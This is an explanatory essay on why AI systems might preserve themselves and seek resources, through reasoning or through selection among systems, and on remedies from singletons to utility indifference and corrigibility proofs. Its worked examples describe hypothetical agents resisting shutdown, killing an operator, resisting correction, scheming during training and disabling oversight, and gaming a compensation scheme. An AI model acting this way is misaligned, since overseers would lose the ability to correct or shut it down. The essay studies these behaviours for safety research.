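# Remedies for AI self-preservation and resource-seeking under reasoning-based and selection-based explanations

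## Two explanations of AI drives and the remedies each suggests

In AI safety research, a drive is a tendency, such as self-preservation or resource-seeking, that researchers expect in many AI systems whatever their final goals. For example, a program that plays chess and one that runs a warehouse have different goals, but both might come to resist shutdown and gather more computing power than anyone intended.

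There are two explanations of why AI systems might try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. In the reasoning-based explanation, an agent adopts a drive because it works out that the drive serves its goals. In the selection-based explanation, a drive spreads because people keep, copy or fund the systems that have it more than the systems that lack it, whether or not any of those systems reason about it. The obvious remedy is to change the agent in the first case and the competition between systems in the second. Most proposed remedies are designed for one of these causes, so it is unclear how well they work when the other is operating.

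### The reasoning route

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, which leaves room for remedies. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) applied the argument to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. The argument assumes only that a system picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

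Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarises the argument: a robot that is switched off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. Calculating expected utility makes this step explicit. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how desirable it is. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average utility, where each outcome is weighted by its probability.

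Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and that it will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running. There is a one-in-five chance that its operator pulls the plug tonight, in which case it wins none. If the robot leaves the plug alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800 games. If it gives up 10 games to spend time making the plug impossible to pull, it wins 990 for certain, so it guards the plug. In general, if *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* the number of games the robot would win by running on, and *c* the number it gives up to prevent shutdown, it expects to win more by preventing shutdown whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. Here *pV* is 200, so the robot would give up anything short of 200 games to stay on. The robot's utility includes no term for survival, and it protects itself only because it has to be on to win.

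*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose utility function values only chess. If the robot believes its operator will keep trying to unplug it, it can score higher by killing the operator, because its utility function puts no negative weight on murder. The robot also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, since more computing power means better moves and more money buys chess books and tutors.

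In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gave a more guarded version of the argument, called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing is a fairly convergent aim in modern societies.

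His list includes self-preservation for any agent whose goal extends some way into the future. But he thought that preserving one's final goals was in a sense more fundamental. A program that can copy itself exactly may lose little when one copy stops, but if someone rewrites its goals, its future self will no longer work toward its current ones. An agent that reasons this way has reason to resist correction as well as shutdown.

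Bostrom's argument for resource-seeking also covers agents with apparently modest goals. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to count them repeatedly, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has met its goal. It will keep checking and acquiring resources as long as doing so has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action scores higher. Bostrom expected even an agent without rivals to acquire resources. But he allowed that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology, or for a latecomer whose competitors have already taken the available resources.

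Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called these arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and people still dispute them in much the same terms. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world. Her objection questions whether real systems, or real people, are much like the chess robot, which has one goal and no other considerations to weigh against it. It does not challenge the arithmetic in that example. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given AI system is like the robot, and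 the answer may well depend on how developers train the system and what they tell it to do.

### The selection route

Another objection leads to the second explanation. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and that AI systems have no such instinct because they never went through natural selection. This doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot resists being unplugged without any such instinct. Zador and LeCun also assume that nothing like natural selection acts on AI systems.

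The conditions usually given for selection to act on AI systems come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out his 1978 version: individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring (unequal copying). These conditions don't require genes or life.

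In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. There are many systems, and they differ in goals and abilities. Developers build new systems out of old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. Some systems spread further than others. The fitness of a type of system is the rate at which people copy or retain it, relative to its rivals. A lineage is a line of systems that inherit weights, instructions or design from one another. Inheritance is looser here than in biology. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which matches evolutionary terms to their AI counterparts, includes "Lamarckian" inheritance, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones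 learned.

Even when the conditions are met, a trait may fail to spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, pointed out that a trait can be associated both with having many offspring and with having offspring that resemble their parents, yet the parents with many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. For example, a stubborn AI assistant could win many customers, but its developer might train the stubbornness out of each successor.

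Hendrycks's core argument has two premises. The first is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between armed forces weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape the systems. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones, because less scrupulous designs will outcompete them. He compares, for example, an agent that follows the rule "never break the law" with one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, some of which occasionally give it an advantage.

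His example for self-preservation assumes even less, since neither system has to know what an off-switch is. One AI system is easy to deactivate, and the other is so embedded in daily operations that deactivating it is a nuisance. People are more likely to switch off the easy one, so the embedded one is more likely to remain in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at each round of upgrades companies retire 20% of the easy systems and 5% of the embedded ones, then replace them with copies of whatever is still running. If embedded systems start as 1% of the population, they are the majority after 27 rounds.

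That is why "selfish" in Hendrycks's argument describes behaviour and not intent. He compares AI systems to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke intends no harm; it behaves this way because flukes that did so left more offspring. Hendrycks says that when an AI system automates a task and leaves someone jobless, this too is often selfish behaviour without intent. Because he uses the word so broadly, showing that selection favours selfish systems in his sense would not show that it favours dangerous ones.

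His historical evidence is also indirect. He describes a move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose explicit rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that perform better but that nobody fully understands. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance under competition, but not self-preservation spreading.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), argues that selection does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, since the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, as dog breeders do, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing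 AIs* (2026) notes that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), warn that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of complex systems have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and such tests can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure.

### Where a remedy can break the chain

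On the reasoning route, the place to intervene is the agent's choice. The chess robot guards its plug because running on is worth far more to it than shutdown, and because it acts on that difference. A designer can try to shrink the difference, cancel it, or build an agent that defers to its operators regardless. Remedies of this sort, which change what one AI system wants or how it chooses, are agent-side remedies:

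- Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people in charge.
- Utility indifference compensates an agent for shutdown, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing it.
- Bounded objectives limit how much an agent wants, how hard or how long it pursues it, or how much side effect it may have.

On the selection route, the place to intervene is what people copy, or what copies itself. Someone can narrow the range of systems on offer, stop a trait from passing to successors, or change which systems prosper. Environment-side remedies do this by changing the competition among AI systems, or among the people who build them:

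- A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which could hold competition below it in check.
- Coordination agreements bind rival developers or states to common limits, so that none of them loses by holding back.
- Replication limits restrict who may copy an AI system, and whether it may copy itself.
- Slower races ease the pressure on developers to skip the safety tax, the performance they give up to make a system safer.

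Omohundro and Hendrycks, who described these explanations, each proposed both kinds of remedy. Omohundro wanted machines to have cooperative goals and to operate within a legal and enforcement structure. Hendrycks proposed work on AI objectives and on institutions.

### One behaviour, two possible causes

Reasoning and selection can operate at once, and each can influence the other. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro observed that competitors exploit irrational behaviour in markets and in nature, so economics and evolution both push agents towards rationality. Selection may therefore produce the reasoning agents described in the first explanation. Agents that reason can also act in ways that make their own selection more likely.

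*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how this might happen inside a single model. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", computations within the model that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that lead to rewarded actions. Some patterns might seek reward for its own sake, and others might be a patchwork of habits that happen to score well. Another might be a schemer, which has some long-term goal and behaves well in training because it expects more power after release. All of them could act almost identically during training but differently in deployment, where the schemer has reason to disable oversight and the patchwork may keep acting as before. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the selection model leaves out the effect of an AI system's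 own reflection on its motives, which might be the dominant cause.

An outside observer may not be able to tell which explanation applies. Suppose a company's AI agent advises against installing an easy off-switch, saying it would make the service less reliable. The agent may have reasoned that it cannot finish its tasks if someone switches it off. Or earlier versions that happened to give such advice may have stayed in service longer, and developers built the current version from them. Both explanations may be true, or neither may be and the advice is simply sound. The advice reads the same in every case, so whoever picks a remedy may be addressing the wrong cause.

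| | When the reasoning route is operating | When the selection route is operating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-side remedy | Does the change remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, or does the agent find another way to the same end? | Do systems with the change, and their successors, stay in use against rivals without it? |
| Environment-side remedy | Does an agent that reasons its way to self-preservation stop once its rivals are gone or under restraint? | Does the measure change which systems spread, and does it last when someone could gain by breaking it? |

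## Philosophical arguments for changing the competitive environment

Philosophers were arguing for changes to the competitive environment well before AI companies began competing with one another. Nick Bostrom (2004) made this argument in detail in *The Future of Human Evolution*, eight years before his paper on instrumental convergence. He worried mainly that competition would eliminate the things people value, and he said little about machines that resist shutdown, but his argument applies to any trait that people want and competition selects against.

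### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Many of the competitors in Bostrom's scenarios are uploads, which are computer emulations of human brains. An upload can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy doesn't have to grow up. In one scenario, uploads start outsourcing skills they used to have themselves. An upload might hire an arithmetic module, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious, but nonstop drudgery has replaced humour, love, games and other things they once enjoyed for their own sake.

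Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic". He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that competition favours them or that it doesn't, and he asks what could be done if it doesn't. He finds only two remedies, which are to prevent the other types from arising or to change which traits succeed, so that eudaemonic agents do best in at least some niche. Voluntary restraint won't work, because agents that show no restraint will, by assumption, outgrow those that do.

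The same choice arises with AI drives. If systems that accept shutdown keep losing customers to systems that are hard to remove, someone has to either stop developers from building the hard-to-remove systems or change the market so that accepting shutdown gives a system a competitive advantage.

Preventing mutation looks promising at first because digital copying can be almost perfect. Organisms mutate partly because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. A computer can use redundant information in a file to find and correct errors, and it can be set to run a copy only after repeated checks show that it matches the original. Designers could also encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that a random change would almost certainly produce a broken copy rather than a slightly different competitor.

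Two minds that start with identical code can diverge. They learn different things, acquire new abilities and pick up ideas from others, and modules taken from several minds may behave unexpectedly when combined. Checking the code when it is copied does not detect any of this. For example, a company might install a thousand exact copies of an AI agent, each with its own memory and tools. All would pass the check, but a year later one might have developed a habit of making itself hard to replace.

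Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" might help, in which an upload gives someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to reverse any change it would not have approved beforehand. But he thinks ruling out every unwanted variant may require a society that bans experiment, enhancement and reorganisation, which he considers undesirable in itself. Prevention also fails if the starting population includes a few agents bent on multiplying, and Bostrom is sure some living people would copy themselves freely if they could. He therefore thinks prevention can play at most an auxiliary role, for example through a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

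The remaining option is to change which traits are fit. Laws and institutions already help determine who prospers, so Bostrom doesn't think it would be strange to adjust them deliberately. He prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban. A tax on outsourcing, for example, would confine it to the tasks where it brings the greatest returns. He doubts that a free market alone would protect eudaemonic agents. More productive agents might rob them or lobby governments for favourable laws. Eudaemonic agents might also change their preferences or have offspring with different ones. Even if a million people want such agents to exist in the distant future, each of them can leave the others to pay for it.

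Any government could impose such taxes at home, but Bostrom argues that selection would then reappear among governments. As a made-up example, suppose two equally rich states grow at 4% a year until one adopts a protective policy that cuts its growth to 3%. After a century its rival is 2.6 times as rich, and after five centuries about 125 times as rich. In a population of uploads this could happen much faster. The protective state might also foresee this and drop the policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no rival to fall behind.

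A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton might leave most of daily life alone. Bostrom's *What is a singleton?* (2006) allows for good, bad and neutral ones. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. He also treats what policies to promote now as a separate question, even if a singleton turns out to be the only cure in the long run.

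The step from local powers to a singleton can be challenged, because it requires both that the protective policy slows growth and that the richer state's lead eventually lets it crowd out or overpower the poorer one.

### Alternatives to a single world power

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he looks for ways to prevent this with or without a world government. His historical example is agriculture, which spread without anyone deciding that humanity should farm. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to beat hunter-gatherers in fights over territory, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished.

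Assadi lists three conditions that might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central power. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. If nothing else would work, the chance of an evolutionary future has a lower limit:

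P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Anyone who puts each of these three probabilities at 50% should think an evolutionary future is at least 12.5% likely. Lowering this minimum below 1% requires much lower probabilities, such as 20% each, which gives 0.8%. The true probability could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi adds that the estimate should be lower if humanity might go extinct, or lose power to uncontrolled AI systems, before competition has had its full effect.

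Bostrom would count some of the coordination Assadi describes as a singleton, since a stable alliance can be one, and Assadi himself says the boundary between such coordination and world government may be fuzzy. Assadi's evidence that people can manage without a central power includes the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

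Cheating is harder to spot in software than a boat in the wrong place. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that simulated a disarmament treaty. Entrants had to write an inspection program that looked honest to expert readers but helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a nuclear weapon. A state could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Developers who agreed to limit what their AI systems do would face a similar problem if they had to check one another's code.

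Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will coordinate far better than people do. Some writers expect them to, because they could show each other their code and modify themselves to keep promises. Assadi argues that if those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about themselves from examining their code than we would from examining our brains. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

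A strong defensive advantage would make a different step in Bostrom's argument fail, because a state could fall behind in wealth and still keep its own laws. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, for example, kept their way of life while ships could not reach them, even though farmers had displaced similar groups on the continents. Safety from invasion would leave a government free to regulate rival AI systems inside its country, but the government would still have to choose to do so.

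Assadi doubts that anyone can do much about competitive drift, because any argument that competition shapes history is also a reason to doubt that a deliberate policy will change its course. He also shares Bostrom's fear of global tyranny. The subjects of a world state would have no outside society to compare it with, and its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a million years of world government would be only a small part of the time the earth can support life.

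Hendrycks, who argued that selection favours selfish AI systems, recommended that developers shape AI systems' goals, constrain their actions, and help to build institutions that encourage cooperation. One such institution is his proposed "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperative AI systems that would keep selfish ones in check, named after the sovereign power in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. The group would have to remain stronger than any alliance of the systems it polices. Its members would also have to stay cooperative after gaining that power, so the institution depends on developers having already succeeded in shaping the goals of some AI systems.

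*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that aligning each AI system would not be enough to keep people in control. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over that work, this reason weakens, even if every system does what its owner asks. For example, a firm may replace its staff with obedient AI agents because its competitors have done so, and a government may come to depend on the taxes such firms pay. Neither can then afford to switch the agents off, even though no agent has resisted shutdown. A remedy that changes only the agents would miss this problem, since they already do what their owners ask.

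### How strong selection would be

All these proposals assume that selection is strong enough to need restraining. Limited resources and competing copies are not enough to establish that, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He used Price's equation, which in its simplest form is:

change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

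Relative fitness here is the number of copies that a type leaves, divided by the population average. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and it is zero if either doesn't vary. Suppose half of a company's AI agents resist replacement. At each upgrade the resisters leave 1.1 copies each on average, and the others leave 0.9. The covariance between resisting and relative fitness is 0.05, so the share of resisters rises from 50% to 55%. If only one agent in a thousand resists, the same advantage raises their share from 0.1% to about 0.12%. If all the agents are identical, the share doesn't change.

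The trait also has to pass reliably from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky's example is corporations, which compete, sometimes go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies. But a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because a company's character depends heavily on its senior staff, who can't be copied. The effects of selection therefore mostly disappear after several generations. DNA replicates accurately enough that a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations, and other genes can then build on it. Yudkowsky concluded that evolution produces complex adaptations only when substantial variation, accurate long-term inheritance and frequent replacement of the population persist through many rounds of selection.

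AI systems only partly meet these conditions. Copies of a single model inherit everything, but they start out identical, so there is little to select among. Successive models differ a good deal, but engineers redesign them each time, and there have been few generations. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, blind selection should so far have contributed much less to their design than engineers have.

A reader's comment below Yudkowsky's post points out a gap in this reassurance. Complex adaptations may need many rounds of selection, but a simple change can matter after one. Suppose tiny machines copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a copying error disables that circuit in one machine, its descendants will multiply without limit, without needing any new abilities. An AI system's willingness to accept shutdown could be just as easy to lose. In the example of the company's agents, the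 resisters start at one in a thousand and become the majority after 35 upgrades.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich raise another objection to Hendrycks, about who does the selecting. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring and no one guides the outcome. By contrast, AI companies copy ideas from one another's models, which mixes the lines of descent, and they make large changes deliberately. Most importantly, people who can foresee some of the consequences decide what to build.

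They compare AI development with domestication. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet most are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. In his essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) judges domestication by how far humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet the test, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. Companies decide which systems to release, and they quickly remove behaviour that upsets their customers.

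Boudry argues that competition between companies need not change this, because ruthless competitors can still sell safe products. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, since an airline that neglects safety risks its reputation and survival. Nuclear power also became safer despite early fears that competition would erode standards. He adds that even hostile governments have no use for an AI system that might turn on them.

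These examples support Boudry's argument less than he wants. Plane crashes are widely reported, but an AI system that has become hard to remove may look like a reliable product. The embedded system in Hendrycks's example stays in use because removing it is a nuisance. Its owners control its reproduction and still spread the trait, even if they never wanted a system that protects itself. Nuclear power supports the argument even less, since Boudry credits its safety largely to public fear and complains that the resulting regulation is now excessive. There, people changed which traits selection favours, as Bostrom recommended. If the domestication reply is correct, customers and regulators currently favour docile AI systems, and the task is to make sure they continue to.

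Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, if that control ended, "feral" AI systems reproducing and competing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Their disagreement is partly about how near such a situation is. Müller and colleagues think that current trends may soon produce evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all undergo Darwinian evolution. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they suggest that the point at which AI can evolve towards ever greater complexity may matter more than the arrival of human-level intelligence.

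Part of their case is that AI need not evolve as slowly as animals do. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable systems could improve themselves by design and pass the improvements on, rather than wait for useful random changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model might also predict what it needs in order to copy itself and survive, then find the code and add it, much as bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated lineages. Boudry and Friederich treat the sharing of improvements between lineages as a reason to think that AI evolution is less Darwinian. But sharing could also make a dangerous trait spread faster, because the trait would no longer have to arise separately in each lineage.

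None of this establishes that AI systems already evolve in the dangerous sense. In a published commentary, Boudry called Müller and colleagues' estimate of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime overstated. They answered with the precautionary principle, on which uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Their first measure is central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which they say must be absolute and complete. That is a lot to ask based on an uncertain forecast, though it would add little burden if companies already have the control that Boudry describes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and open evolution until someone can measure it. They propose assessing whether the whole system around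 a model, not just the model, has become able to evolve.

Human control also becomes harder to maintain when AI systems design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* points out that future traits would then depend partly on how well earlier systems designed and propagated their descendants. A company might still approve every release but understand less and less about the systems it releases.

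### Competing without losing one's values

Strong selection might still leave an agent's values intact. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012, according to Assadi. Suppose two civilisations start to colonise space at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The second puts no resources into happiness, but the first can expand just as single-mindedly if it waits to create happy lives until there is nothing left to claim.

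The disadvantage of waiting could be tiny. Each probe has to carry a great deal of information anyway, so an instruction to switch to other goals later would add almost nothing to its mass. If that instruction slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Even that difference in speed would eventually be decisive over an unlimited distance, but the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how far the probes can race.

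The plan depends on the agents' values staying the same during the journey, so it faces Bostrom's problem of copies that change as they learn. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes one way to deal with this problem. An organisation could test an upload's loyalties thoroughly, save the upload and make copies from the saved version. The copies would agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences could change their values. The plan also requires agents to give up present enjoyment for a very distant benefit and to hold what they have claimed once the race is over, and Assadi considers both uncertain.

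This is a serious objection to Bostrom's worry about lost values, because competition need not destroy what an agent cares about. It does much less to address worries about AI drives. The patient civilisation grabs resources as fast as its rival for as long as the race lasts, and it has to protect itself to reach the end. An AI system that followed the same strategy would show both drives, even if its final goals were admirable. It would also have adopted these drives by reasoning, having worked out that competing hard now serves its goals later.

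### Reasoning agents without rivals

The chess robot's calculation does not involve competitors, so it would resist being unplugged even if no other robots existed. Boudry and Friederich recognise this as a separate problem and treat instrumental convergence as outside the scope of their paper. Breeding docile systems might still help, but only if it changed how they reason or their goals. Boudry's own essay suggests that talk of AI "goals" is misleading. If he is right, the reasoning-based argument is weaker than Omohundro thought, but for reasons unrelated to domestication.

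An agent with no competitors needs no defences against them and has less reason to seize resources before someone else does. But it also finds all resources still available, unlike the latecomer in Bostrom's 2012 paper, so ending the competition could make resource-seeking more attractive to it.

A world authority could also try to deter an agent that reasons. With the earlier numbers, the robot expects 800 games if it leaves the plug alone and 990 if it successfully guards it. Suppose the authority foils one attempt in five and switches the robot off each time. Trying to guard the plug then yields an average of 0.8 × 990 = 792 games, so the robot does slightly better by leaving it alone.

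This deterrence works only because the operator probably wasn't going to pull the plug. If the chance of shutdown is 90% instead of 20%, leaving the plug alone is worth 100 games and guarding it is still worth 792. To deter the agent, the authority would have to foil about nine attempts in ten. Deterrence is therefore weakest when people have firmly decided to switch a system off, which is when they most need it to work. It also weakens as the agent gets better at avoiding detection.

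An authority over many AI systems would therefore want them to obey without being watched. Bostrom reached the same conclusion when he asked how a singleton could enforce its laws across interstellar distances. He proposed giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey those laws and requiring that its offspring share the desire. The singleton's long-term stability would depend on this agent-side remedy.

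If the singleton is itself an AI system, whether the remedy works depends on that system's goals. Bostrom's list includes a "benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful superintelligent machine", and the argument holds only if the machine is both. To last, a singleton must have no outside competitors and must prevent any internal challenge to its constitution. An AI system that did this would be protecting itself and controlling resources on the largest possible scale. Changing the environment in this way would therefore create an agent with the drives the remedy was meant to prevent.

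Such a singleton could also arise without anyone choosing it. Assadi discusses how a sudden acceleration in economic growth might let one country conquer the rest, and he notes that the winner could instead be an AI system acting against its creators' wishes. Selection among AI systems might then end, but no rival would remain to displace the winner if its goals were bad.

Assadi also thinks advanced AI could help people choose their future, because AI systems don't have to age or die and could preserve complicated values indefinitely. If their goals drifted, people might be able to reset them to an earlier state. But Bostrom's argument that agents will tend to protect their current goals applies to resets too, so the plan works only if the agent is corrigible. A world government run by people could require every developer to build AI systems that accept shutdown, so that safe developers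 wouldn't lose customers to unsafe competitors. This too would work only if someone had found a way to build such systems.

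## Formal results on agents that accept shutdown

Since about 2010, researchers have tried to define a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown. They usually study a simplified setting with one agent and one off-button, where they can prove whether a proposed goal gives the agent any reason to interfere with the button.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements. A corrigible agent must:

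- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never has an incentive to mislead its programmers. They rejected keeping the agent's goal and adding penalties for lying, blocking the shutdown button and so on, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to do it that the penalties don't cover. They used the shutdown button as a small test case. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A satisfactory goal would make the agent shut down when they press it,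 give it no reason to prevent or cause the press, lead it to build only obedient successors, and otherwise let it do its job.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent system would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Utility indifference is meant to remove this incentive by compensating the system for whatever it would lose.

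Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 4 if its operators shut it down, and shutdown has a 50% chance unless the agent blocks the shutdown button. Blocking the button reduces its utility by 1. The agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it blocks it, so it blocks it. If the operators compensate the agent with 6 units of utility whenever they shut it down, it gets 10 whether or not it is shut down. Blocking the button still yields only 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

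The compensation can also be too high. The table includes a third option, in which the agent gives up 1 to make sure the button gets pressed.

| Compensation for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **9** | 3 |
| 6 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 9 | **13** |

An overcompensated agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose, so that its programmers press it. To avoid both problems, the compensation has to follow this rule:

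compensation = expected utility if nobody presses the button − expected utility if somebody does

The compensation also has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 50 from continuing to run, it needs a compensation of 46, not 6. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with the correct compensation will not give up any utility just to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. They also found two ways such an agent still misbehaves.

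The compensation depends on the utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence when the button gets pressed. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the compensation raises the utility after tails to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. In a more serious case, an agent might commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news, so that people shut it down.

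The other failure concerns the systems that the agent builds. Suppose it has to write software to control construction machinery. If the software obeys the button, the agent gets 10 if nobody presses it and 4 if somebody does. Software that ignores the button is slightly quicker to write, so the agent gets 10.1 if nobody presses it, but −100 if somebody does, because the machines keep going. The compensation for a press is 6 with the obedient software and 110.1 with the other, so the agent's total is 10 or 10.1 respectively, whether or not anybody presses the button. The agent therefore writes the software that ignores the button, and would do so however bad the consequences of a failed shutdown were.

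Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that utility indifference secures only weak obedience, and only under several assumptions. A weakly obedient agent shuts down when asked in the situations that actually arise, while an obedient agent would also shut down if asked in situations where nobody actually asks. For example, a chatbot whose users never ask it to stop during a sale could be weakly obedient even if it would ignore such a request. One of the assumptions, which the construction software violates, is that the agent can still shut down completely, including its subagents, whatever it did earlier.

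Causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016, does better. The agent considers how its plan would turn out if someone gave the shutdown instruction and if nobody did, and ignores any effect its actions have on which case occurs. With the two cases weighted equally, the obedient software scores 10 + 4 = 14 and the other software scores 10.1 − 100 = −89.9, so the agent writes the obedient version. It also gains nothing from the arm, because assuming the button stays unpressed doesn't make the coin more likely to land heads. But Carey and Everitt had to assume that such an agent would leave people well enough informed to know when to ask for shutdown, since causal indifference gives it no reason to inform them.

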